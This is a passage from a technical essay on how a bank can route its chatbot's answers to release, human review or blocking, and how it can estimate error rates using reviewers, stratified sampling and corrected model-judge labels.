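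Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 flagged answers and each marks 250 as false. They would agree on 62.5% of the answers by chance alone, and on about 81% if their kappa is 0.5. Even with that much agreement, the second reviewer marks only about 156 of the 250 answers that the first marks as false. If the bank built a filter that copied the second reviewer perfectly and tested it against the first reviewer's labels, the filter's recall and precision would both be only about 62%.

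Such a kappa is realistic for detailed rules, at least when software does the checking. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.505 between two automated verifiers that compared claims with medical guidelines. Most of the rejected claims had changed a threshold or the scope of a recommendation. Bank fees have similar conditions, such as the point at which a repayment exceeds the free allowance.

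Reviewers can agree much more often when the questions are precise. In *SecondChance* (2026), two researchers independently reviewed ten conversations in which an AI agent had made an error. They answered six narrow questions about each conversation, such as whether the user had explicitly agreed to a correction, rather than judging whether the agent had behaved well. They could answer "Unsure", and the researchers had refined the instructions on separate cases. The two reviewers agreed on all 60 answers. Ten conversations is a small sample, and ordinary staff would probably agree less often than these reviewers, who were both authors of the study.

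The right response to a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If they disagree about whether the charge is 2% or 3%, one of them is wrong, and the bank can check the current price list to see which. If they disagree about whether "The charge is 3%" is misleading without mention of the free allowance, they are applying different standards. The bank can then write a rule that every answer about early repayment must mention the allowance, and relabel old answers under that rule so that its error rates remain comparable.

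Questions of suitability and tone are harder to reduce to a rule. One reviewer may think it considerate to suggest that a 74-year-old customer ask a relative first, while another finds it condescending. A majority vote would settle the label but could overrule the only reviewer who recognised the problem. The bank can instead keep both verdicts and report its error rate as a range. Even when two reviewers agree, they can both be making the same mistake, as two models can.

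## Which answers should be released, blocked or sent to a person?

Because human review is expensive, a firm has to decide which answers are risky enough to justify it. The risk depends on how likely an answer is to be false and how much harm it would do if it were. For example, an error in a repayment charge matters more than an error in a branch's opening time.

### Comparing the costs

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is false, *L* the loss if a false answer reaches the customer, *h* the chance that a reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of a review, including the delay.

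Releasing the answer costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*, because the firm pays for every review and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses the error. Review is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > *c*/(*hL*)

Suppose a review costs £2: £1 for three minutes of a reviewer's time and £1 for the customer's wait. Suppose also that reviewers catch 85% of the false answers they see, slightly more than the best group in the Irons experiment. If a false answer would cost £100, the firm should review any answer with more than about a 2.4% chance of being false.

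The firm can also block the answer. This has a cost, *b*, because the customer then has to look elsewhere or ring up. Blocking has a lower expected cost than review when *p* > (*b* − *c*)/((1 − *h*)*L*). The table assumes that *b* is £6.

| Loss from a false answer | Release if *p* is | Review if *p* is | Block if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | Below 47% | Above 47% | Never |
| £100 | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 27% | Above 27% |
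| £5,000 | Below 0.05% | 0.05% to 0.5% | Above 0.5% |

In the running example, 25% of the answers that the filter flags are false, compared with about 0.4% of those it passes. If these rates are the same for every topic, how the bank should treat a flagged answer depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs £5, the bank should release all answers, including the flagged ones. At £100, it should review the flagged answers and release the rest. At £5,000, it should block the flagged answers and review the rest.

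If the chatbot were less accurate and 21.9% of all its answers were false, as Cho and colleagues estimated for hallucinations in the Korean service, about 5.6% of the answers that passed the same filter would be false. If each error cost £100, the bank would have to review the answers that passed as well.

The rule leaves out the cost of good answers that reviewers wrongly reject. If reviewers reject 10% of good answers, at £6 each, the cut-off for review at £100 rises from 2.4% to 3.0%, and the cut-off for blocking falls from 27% to 24%. The rule also assumes that a reviewer who catches an error can supply the right answer at no extra cost.

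### How likely is the answer to be false?

Choosing between release and review is a version of an old problem in pattern recognition, which is deciding when a machine should decline to classify an item. Chow derived a rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of *c*, the machine should decline when its confidence is below 1 − *c*. So if the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine needs at least 80% confidence to answer. This is the routing rule for a reviewer who never makes a mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) extends the rule to errors with different penalties. The machine then declines if the expected penalty for its best answer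 exceeds the penalty for declining.

To apply the rule, a firm only needs to know whether an answer's risk is above or below the cut-off, not the exact probability. With a cut-off of 2.4%, the firm would choose review over release whether the risk is 10% or 20%.

But the probability estimates must be accurate near the cut-off. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which did better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images. A bank could similarly set separate thresholds for answers about fees, eligibility and complaints.

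A filter's score is usually not a probability. To convert it into one, the firm can have people check some answers at each score and count how many are false. If 30% of the answers that score 0.9 are false, then *p* for an answer with that score is 30%.

How well a confidence score predicts accuracy can vary greatly by subject. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) had two small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. The score was a useful guide to accuracy on mathematics questions but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

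If a firm lets the chatbot's model decide when to call a person, how often it does so may depend heavily on which model the firm uses. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including loan approvals and hotel bookings. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Even when the models were told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, they differed widely in how readily they escalated. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the likely accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. The models' size and family did not predict how cautious they were.

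Most of the models overestimated their accuracy when they weren't given a figure for it. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, and gave it more time to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. A Qwen model that the researchers trained on worked calculations of this trade-off made almost no mistakes, but its score fell to about 84% when they withheld the accuracy figure. A live chatbot seldom has such a figure, so it seems safer for a bank to apply the rule in ordinary software, using error rates that people have measured, than to leave the choice to the model.

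Those error rates are hard to learn because the firm finds out whether an answer was false only if somebody checks it. If the first few reviewed answers about savings rates happen to be right, the firm might conclude that the topic is safe, stop reviewing it, and never discover its mistake.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far. It sends more answers to people at first and fewer as results come in. They measured each policy's extra cost compared with a policy given the true accuracies from the start. On the medical questions, a policy that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of their best algorithm. The difference was much smaller on mathematics, where the scores were more reliable. The simulations assumed that the human experts were always right.

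### Routing with a statistical guarantee

Another approach is to choose a maximum error rate and let the threshold follow from it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for model judges. Their judges predict which of two texts people would prefer, but the procedure could also apply to a judge that marks answers as true or false:

1. People label a set of cases, usually 500 in these tests.
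2. The software starts with a very strict threshold, so that the judge decides only the cases it is most confident about.
3. It counts how often the judge disagrees with people on those cases, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate that allows for chance.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step, and stops before the upper limit exceeds the target.

The method guarantees, with a chosen probability (90% in the tests), that the judge disagrees with people in at most a target share *α* of the cases it decides. If a cheap judge's confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger model. Cases that no model can decide confidently are left undecided, and a bank could send them to reviewers.

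To estimate the judge's confidence, the researchers show it examples of several people's past choices and have it imitate each person in turn. If the imitations disagree, confidence is low. This method roughly halved the calibration error of GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study.

When the target was 90% agreement on summaries of online posts, the method met it in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials and decided 55.7% of the cases. Using GPT-4's own confidence without adjustment decided 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42.0% of trials. The method's guarantee therefore leaves far more cases undecided.

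The guarantee covers only agreement with the people who labelled the cases, and they may be wrong. It is also an average, so the judge could meet a bank's target overall and still fail badly on one product or group of customers. Finally, it assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. When Jung and colleagues tested the method on answers from chatbots that were not in the labelled set, it still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but a new price list or product could be a bigger change.

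A bank would also need a much stricter target. To show with 90% confidence that at most 0.5% of released answers are false, it would need to check at least 460 answers above the threshold and find no errors.

### How good is the reviewer?

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every declined case, as if all cases were equally easy for the person who receives them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue in *Predict Responsibly* that a model should also take account of that person's strengths and weaknesses, an approach they call learning to defer. In their example, a model has low confidence about a rare type of skin cancer but should still make the prediction, because the doctor is even worse at recognising it. They prove that their method reduces to Chow's rule if the person's expected loss is the same in every case.

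A bank should use a different *h* for each topic, because an uncertain answer should go to a person only if that person is likely to do better. Reviewers might catch 90% of wrong fees, which they can look up, but only 30% of unsuitable suggestions. With the same costs as before and a loss of £100, the cut-off for reviewing an answer about fees would be a 2.2% risk of error. For suitability, review would never be the cheapest choice. The bank should release suggestions with a risk below 6% and block the rest, or find reviewers with the right expertise.

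Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train such a system by treating "defer" as one more possible output of the model. They prove that, with enough data, their training objective leads to the best combined system of model and expert. The training requires examples of the expert's decisions, including mistakes, which a bank would have only if it recorded what its reviewers released and why.

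Learning to defer is better supported by theory than by practical evidence. Madras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy and fairness, but they simulated the human decision-makers because real data were hard to obtain.

### Reviewing some answers or all of them

The example bank's filter flags 3,250 answers a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about 163 hours, or about 23 people working seven hours each. Reviewing all 50,000 daily answers would take 2,500 hours, or about 357 people.

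If reviewers catch 85% of the 800 flagged errors, they miss 120. The filter passes another 200, so 320 false answers reach customers. If reviewers checked every answer and still caught 85% of the errors, that number would fall to 150. The extra reviews would cost £93,500 a day, or £550 for each additional error caught, compared with less than £10 for each error caught by reviewing only flagged answers.

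Reviewers may do worse when they check everything, though. Only one answer in 50 would be false, and people probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If they caught less than 68% of the false answers, more than 320 would get through, and the bank would have worse results with about 15 times the workload.

A bank with a fixed number of reviewers should rank answers by the loss a review can be expected to prevent, *phL*, divided by the time the review takes. Ranking by *p* alone would put a 50% risk of a £5 loss ahead of a 3% risk of a £5,000 loss. Wang caught 45% of errors by reviewing a fifth of answers, but that figure counts all errors equally, so it doesn't measure how much loss the reviews prevented.

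### How long will the customer wait?

A customer who sends a secure message may not mind waiting an hour, but in a live chat even two minutes of silence can seem like a fault. The customer may leave, also call the bank, or act on a guess.

The wait depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, treats escalation as a queue and uses a standard formula from call-centre planning. If answers arrive at a rate *λ*, each of *n* reviewers can handle *μ* answers in the same period, and *P* is the chance that an answer has to wait at all, then:

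average wait = *P*/(*nμ* − *λ*)

The bottom of the fraction is the team's spare capacity, and as it approaches zero, the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula to the example bank, assuming its 3,250 flagged answers arrive at random over a ten-hour day and take an average of three minutes each to review.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before the review starts |
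|---|---|---|
| 16 | Overloaded | Keeps growing |
| 17 | 96% | 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 81% | 14 seconds |

With 18 reviewers, a lasting 10% rise in flagged answers would eventually increase the average wait from one minute to about 23 minutes. A small change to the filter's threshold could easily cause such a rise. *SARC* therefore requires firms to set the escalation rule and the number of reviewers together. *Learning When to Automate* (2026), which studies services where a chatbot answers first and a person takes over if necessary, also treats the two as a single decision.

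Larger review teams need proportionally fewer spare people. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites the square-root staffing principle, a 1981 result by Halfin and Whitt. The spare capacity a team needs grows roughly with the square root of its workload, so a team with four times the work needs only about twice as many spare people. This favours one shared pool of reviewers over a small team for each product, if the reviewers know enough about all the products.

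Waiting also changes the routing rule, because *c* includes the cost of the delay. If a long queue raises the cost of the wait from £1 to £4, the cut-off at £100 rises from 2.4% to 5.9%. Once a review costs more than £5.10 in total, it is never the cheapest choice, whatever the loss from an error, so the bank should release or block every answer until the queue shortens.

Wang and Rachev prove a general version of this in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026). Each answer in the queue delays the ones behind it, so the risk needed to justify a review should rise with the backlog. This threshold should fall when the model becomes less reliable, for example because the firm has changed its products, provided the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion.

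In their simulation of content moderation, a policy that adjusted to both the queue and the model's reliability cost 55% less than a fixed threshold. Nearly all of the saving came from adjusting to the queue. A policy that did only that cost 54% less, but it let through severe errors more often. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the flexible policies, because the fixed threshold seems to have sent too few cases to people. It left the reviewers' queue almost empty and had a severe error rate of 41%, against 2.5% for the policy that adjusted to both. A better fixed threshold might have closed much of the gap.

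A review queue can also become too slow to be useful. *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can review it in the time available. Under this rule, a chatbot would withhold an answer about a mortgage charge if no reviewer were free in time. The rule would block many harmless answers if it applied to all of them, so a bank might reserve it for topics where errors are expensive.

### What can the chatbot do instead of holding an answer?

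Sometimes the customer's question is ambiguous. Suppose a customer has two mortgages, one with a 3% early repayment charge and one with none, and asks, "What's the fee if I pay off my mortgage?" Neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can tell which loan the customer means, so asking the customer is quicker and more reliable than sending the question to a reviewer.

Too many questions annoy users, however. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which an AI agent asks a question only if the value of the information it expects to gain outweighs the interruption. Finbot, a prototype assistant for payment queries, applies a similar test. It counts a question as worthwhile only if the question is expected to reduce the chance of picking the wrong payment by more than two percentage points (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, *Finbot*, 2026).

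They tested this with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, playing customers who each had one of eight payments in mind. After Finbot asked up to two questions, its best guess was wrong in 26% of cases with Haiku and 21% with Llama. When the customer had to confirm the payment from a shortlist of two, the share of wrong selections fell to 2.2% with Haiku and 4.0% with Llama. The choice of questions made little difference to these error rates, so most of the improvement came from the confirmation step.

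Confirmation also left many cases unresolved. In 49% of the Haiku cases and 30% of the Llama cases, the simulated customer chose neither payment. Showing all eight payments at once led to more correct selections and about as few wrong ones, though a real customer may have hundreds. Real customers may also confirm a payment without reading the details.

Another option is to give a pre-approved answer. Finbot checks each draft against the customer's records and the bank's policies, and tries to repair any draft that fails. If the repair also fails, it can quote the relevant policy passage. In 30 test cases with answers written by Llama, adding this last step cut refusals from 13 to 4, and the two assessors, a language model and a co-author, found no wrong answers among those released. The policies were fictional, but the step was clearly useful because the checks had blocked 16 of 29 correct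 first drafts.

Blocking an answer costs less when the customer receives approved text instead. In the earlier example, suppose a customer who receives approved text is only £2 worse off than one who receives a full answer. The bank should then never pay £2 for a review. It should release the low-risk answers and replace the others with approved text. This works for "How is the early repayment charge calculated?" but less well for "How much will I pay?"

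Handing the whole conversation to an employee takes more staff time than checking one answer, but the employee can ask follow-up questions and deal with several related problems. A handover is most valuable early because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains, a person can do less to help after an irreversible step. For example, a customer who learns about the mortgage charge before repaying can still change their mind.

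Customers care how they are transferred. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed people about "warm" transfers, in which the first agent explains the problem to the next, and "cold" transfers, in which the customer has to start again. People preferred warm transfers even if they had to wait longer. Chatbots typically make cold ones. A bank can make these transfers warmer by passing on the transcript and a short summary. Bank of America passes on the transcript from its chatbot, Erica.

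### Losses that money does not capture

The rule depends on *L*, which is often the hardest figure to estimate. A business might estimate it as Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did for a content moderation system in *LLM Performance Predictors*, from the revenue lost when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. They calculated the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so even with perfect reviewers, the rule here would send a decision to a person only if it was more likely to be wrong than right.

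Measuring the cost of errors by lost revenue would be dangerous for a bank. A customer who pays an unnecessary £2,000 charge because of a false answer may never find out, and so have no reason to leave. The bank would then record no cost for the error. It should count the customer's loss as well as its own.

Even then, some harms are hard to value in money. A false answer about a frozen account could leave someone unable to buy food for a weekend, and an insulting stereotype can do harm without costing the customer money. A bank can still assign these harms a sum, which at least lets others see and challenge its priorities, but people may mistake the bank's guess for a measurement. If the bank sets *L* ten times too low, its cut-off for review will be ten times too high.

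Alternatively, the bank could set fixed limits, such as blocking every answer that contains a slur and requiring a person to handle every question about a customer's death. These limits are easier to explain than a price for distress, but they require staff. Wang and Rachev show that if more answers must go to people than reviewers can handle, no threshold can stop the queue from growing unless the firm breaks its own limit. If the example bank required a person to approve 2,000 answers a day on sensitive topics, it would need 100 hours of review a day before anyone looked at the other flagged answers. Fixed limits are therefore most useful for a few serious harms, with the cost rule used for everything else.

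### Is it fair to route customers differently?

If an unexpected £100 charge would make a customer miss the rent, the real loss might be closer to £400. The cut-off for reviewing answers to that customer would then fall from 2.4% to 0.6%. On this view, the bank applies the same rule to everyone, and vulnerable customers get extra checks because they have more to lose, not because the bank favours them.

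Critics can object that human review also burdens the vulnerable customers it is meant to protect. They may regularly wait several minutes while others get instant answers, and some would rather have a quick answer and risk it being wrong. The bank must also record or infer which customers are vulnerable, and it may make mistakes.

The objection is strongest when the bank holds answers without telling the customer. It is weaker if the bank offers a choice, such as a general answer now or a checked one in five minutes. The bank can also take extra care when customers mention something like losing their job, rather than guessing who needs it from their age or postcode.

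Sending answers to a person because of the customer's ethnicity or dialect is harder to defend, because belonging to a group does not in itself make an error more harmful. If the chatbot gives one group more false answers, extra review would protect its members, but they would also wait longer because of a fault in the bank's software. Extra review could be reasonable until the bank corrects the fault.

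Applying the same confidence threshold to everyone does not guarantee fairness either. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that answer only when their confidence exceeds a single threshold, using five sets of images and text in which the models were known to rely on misleading clues. Overall accuracy rose as the models declined more cases, but the worst-served group usually gained less than the others. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a set of photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell because the model was often most confident when it was wrong.

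A bank with this problem would release confident false answers to one group while its overall figures improved. Jones and colleagues found that the threshold helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. That training required data on group membership, which a bank may not have.

More review helps a group only if the reviewers treat it fairly. Madras and colleagues point out that if the human decision-maker is biased against some people, a less biased model should send that decision-maker fewer of those people's cases. A bank should check that its reviewers are as accurate for one group as for others before sending them more of that group's answers.

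## How many answers must people check to know the error rate?

A bank needs to know how often its chatbot's answers are false before it can decide which ones to review. Its reviewers already check thousands of answers that a filter flags, but they can't calculate the error rate from these alone, because the filter also passes some false answers.

In the running example, the 3,250 flagged answers include 800 false ones, and the 46,750 unflagged answers include another 200. If the unflagged answers included 2,000 false ones instead, the reviewers would see the same queue. The bank therefore has to check a random sample of the unflagged answers too. A sample of 500 would contain about two false answers on average, and about 12% of such samples would contain none.

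Counting only flags can be badly misleading. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, its automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human review found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge behind the gate recorded a suspected bug in 125, but these notes had no effect because the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

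### What a clean sample proves

If a bank checks *n* random answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* answers are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after checking 500 answers and finding no errors, the bank can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.6%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the bank needs to check about 3,000. If one of the answers is wrong, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the bank needs to check about 4,700 answers in total, with no other errors, to show the same thing.

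To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *h*, again with 95% confidence, the bank needs:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*²

With human review of flagged answers, 320 false answers a day still reached the example bank's customers, or 0.64% of the total. Estimating that rate to within 0.2 percentage points means checking about 6,100 answers. At three minutes each, this takes about 305 hours, or 44 working days for one person. Halving the margin would require checking four times as many answers.

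The formula doesn't include the chatbot's total number of answers, so a small bank has to check nearly as many answers as a large one for the same precision, unless the sample would cover much of its chatbot's total.

### Checking more answers where the risk is higher

The bank can estimate the error rate more precisely with the same number of checks by sampling risky answers more heavily and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose that 2,000 of the unflagged answers scored just below the filter's threshold, and that these contain 160 of the 200 false ones. The bank checks 500 of these 2,000 answers at random, and 500 of the other unflagged answers.

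| | Just below the threshold | Other unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,000 | 44,750 |
| False answers among them | 160 | 40 |
| Answers checked | 500 | 500 |
| False answers found, on average | 40 | 0.45 |
| Answers that each checked one represents | 4 | 89.5 |

The bank multiplies each false answer by the number of answers it represents, then adds up the results. On average, this gives 40 × 4 + 0.45 × 89.5, or about 200 false answers. Adding up the errors without this weighting would give an error rate of 4% for unflagged answers, about ten times the true rate.

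If the bank had drawn all 1,000 answers evenly, it would have found about four false ones, and its estimate of 200 false answers would have had a margin of error of about 190 either way. The split sample cuts that margin to about 125, which would take about 2,200 checks with an even draw. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk answers, where each false answer found adds about 90 to the estimate. The best split would put about 700 of the 1,000 checks on low-risk answers, and a bank that checked almost only risky answers would get a less precise estimate.

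Pinterest uses a finer version of this method every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score. Compared with sampling by views alone, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. For a bank that counts each answer once, the corrected estimate would be:

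error rate = Σ(*y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*π*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is false and 0 if it is good, and *π*ᵢ is its chance of selection. Every answer needs some chance of selection, however safe it looks. The risk score does not have to be accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse in a simulation, the estimate stayed correct on average, though its margin grew by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

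Reweighting is least dependable when errors are very rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that direct sampling found no failures for most of the models and types of failure it tested. But some reweighted estimates were far too high because one rare failure in the sample dominated the result. In *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model to choose the cases people label, the margins of error for one set of rare events contained the true value much less often than they should have.

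The method is safer for a test set whose right answers are already known. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses it to shrink a money-laundering test set, keeping every illicit transaction, every hard legitimate one, and a weighted sample of the easy legitimate ones. A bank can't do this with live answers because it doesn't know in advance which are false.

### Why small groups are the hardest to measure

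Comparing groups of customers takes more answers than measuring a single rate. Suppose a bank wants to know whether dialect speakers get more false answers than other customers. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers it must check in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the bank an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its statistical power). Telling a rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 3,800 answers per group. A larger gap needs far fewer answers, about 370 per group to tell 2% from 6%.

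Many groups are too small for this. If 250 of the example bank's 50,000 daily answers are in a minority language, its random sample of 6,100 would include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 were good, the error rate in that language could be as high as 10%. The bank could reach 3,800 by checking every answer in that language for 15 days. For a language with 20 answers a day, that would take more than six months, by which time the bank would probably have changed its products or its model.

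Checking more answers from the majority helps only up to a point. Even if the bank knew the majority's error rate exactly, it would still need to check about 2,300 answers from the smaller group.

The bank can sample small groups more heavily and reweight the overall figure, as it does for risky answers. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes free software that divides a fixed number of human checks among categories such as language or type of question. The bank can also pool several months of results. Another option is to run paired tests, which can include as many questions as the bank likes but cover only those its testers write. If the sample is still too small, the bank should report that it cannot tell whether the group gets worse answers, because "no significant difference" could easily suggest that it had found the service fair.

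### Correcting a model judge's count

A model judge can grade every answer, so it seems a natural way to avoid all this checking. But the share of answers that it flags is not the error rate. In the running example, the filter flags 6.5% of answers, although only 2% are false. If the bank knows the filter's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, it can work backwards from the share flagged:

error rate = (share flagged − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

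Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a filter has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of good answers and *f* is 5%, the corrected rate is 1.5%/75%, or 2%. The result depends heavily on the specificity. The corrected rate would be 0.7% if the specificity were 94%, and 3.3% if it were 96%.

A bank would need a lot of evidence to tell these cases apart. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to reviews of scientific papers. Its judge was right on 91 of 94 negative cases, a specificity of 96.8%. With so few cases, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%, a range that would make the correction useless for a chatbot with a 2% error rate.

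Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the result. If the judge has graded a very large number of answers, the 95% margin is approximately:

1.96 × √[(1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of good and false answers that people have checked to measure the judge's errors. To estimate the example bank's 2% rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 13,600 random answers. If they ignored the judge and counted the false answers themselves, they would need to check only 3,000.

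The correction can still save work if the bank measures the judge's errors once and uses the result for many months. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the mix of good and false answers changes, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. They also show how to choose the balance of good and false answers in the human-checked set to narrow the margin of error.

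No correction can recover the true error rate if the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula then gives an error rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that the method assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's labels without requiring its recall or specificity. The bank takes the judge's average over all answers and adds the average gap between human and judge labels on a random sample:

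error rate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of all answers. In a random sample of 1,000, people find that 2.2% are false, while the judge flags 6.8%. The judge's rate is 4.6 percentage points too high in the sample, so subtracting 4.6 points from 6.5% gives an estimate of 1.9%. This estimate is correct on average even if the judge is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias.

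But a poor judge can make the estimate less precise. By the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the variance in the running example is about 2.6 times that of a plain human count. The filter's many false alarms make the gap between its labels and the human labels harder to measure than the error rate itself.

A tuned version gives the judge less influence when it is less informative:

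error rate = human average on the sample + *λ* × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

The best weight *λ* for the example bank is about 0.24, which gives an estimated error rate of 2.1%. When the judge has graded far more answers than people have, the share of human labels saved is about *ρ*², the square of the correlation between human and judge labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives this rule for comparing translation systems. For the example bank, *ρ*² is about 0.18, so a job that takes 3,000 human checks without the judge would take about 2,460 with it.

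That saving may not justify the trouble. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports worthwhile gains in simulations when *ρ*² was about 0.4 or higher, and Arawjo advises against using the judge at all below 0.2. To reach 0.4 with the same recall, the example bank's filter would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 1.5%.

Published gains are often larger because errors are more common in the tests. If 20% of the example bank's answers were false, the same filter would have a *ρ*² of 0.56 and save more than half of the human checks. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, Merad and colleagues report that 500 human labels and 1,000 judge labels were equivalent to about 1,100 human labels. In their test on real conversations, about half of which were unsafe, the judge overstated the share of unsafe conversations by 13 percentage points,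 but the corrected estimates had reliable margins of error.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. A bank that uses its chatbot's own model as the judge should expect to save less than half.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. At the example bank, a judge that passed every answer would agree with perfect reviewers 98% of the time but find none of the errors. Arawjo gives a subtler example, using simulated scores for two versions of a writing tool. The judge agreed closely with people but favoured longer texts, and its scores showed no difference between the versions. After a correction based on 15 human-scored texts per version, the version with plainer writing was clearly better.

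The tuned method can also fail when there are few human labels, because the bank has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method does worse than a plain human count if the correlation is too low. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2), or about 0.14 with 50 labels. A bank should be more cautious than this threshold suggests, since 50 of its answers would contain only one false answer on average.

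The margin of error can also be too narrow. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a prediction rule fitted to the same labels used for the correction. When a tenth of the data had labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Fitting the rule on one part of the labels and correcting it on another largely solved the problem. A bank should likewise adjust its judge's instructions on one set of answers and measure the judge's errors on another. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version or group in a comparison, but a bank that measures rare errors needs far more.

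### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods assume the human label is correct. If reviewers catch 85% of false answers but wrongly reject 10% of good ones, as assumed earlier for flagged answers, they would mark 11.5% of a random sample as false when the true rate is 2%. The bank would report nearly six times the true error rate. Even if reviewers wrongly rejected only 1% of good answers, the reported rate would be 2.7%.

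Having a more expert reviewer recheck every answer marked as false would remove most of these mistakes. This is practical because only a small part of the sample needs rechecking. It wouldn't catch the errors that the first reviewer missed, so the bank would still report an error rate of 1.7% instead of 2%.

To estimate those misses, the bank can have two people check some of the same answers independently. Zhang and colleagues did this with 80 conversations. One person found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. They disagreed on eight others, and in seven of those, one person had caught a real defect that the other had missed. A count by either person alone would probably have been too low.

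### When the chatbot or the judge changes

An error rate describes the chatbot, documents and customers at the time of the sample. A new model, a new price list or a burst of questions about an interest-rate change can make it out of date. So can a new version of the judge, even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose the example bank's true error rate stays at 2%, but the judge's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6%. If the bank keeps using the old correction, it will report an error rate of 3.3%.

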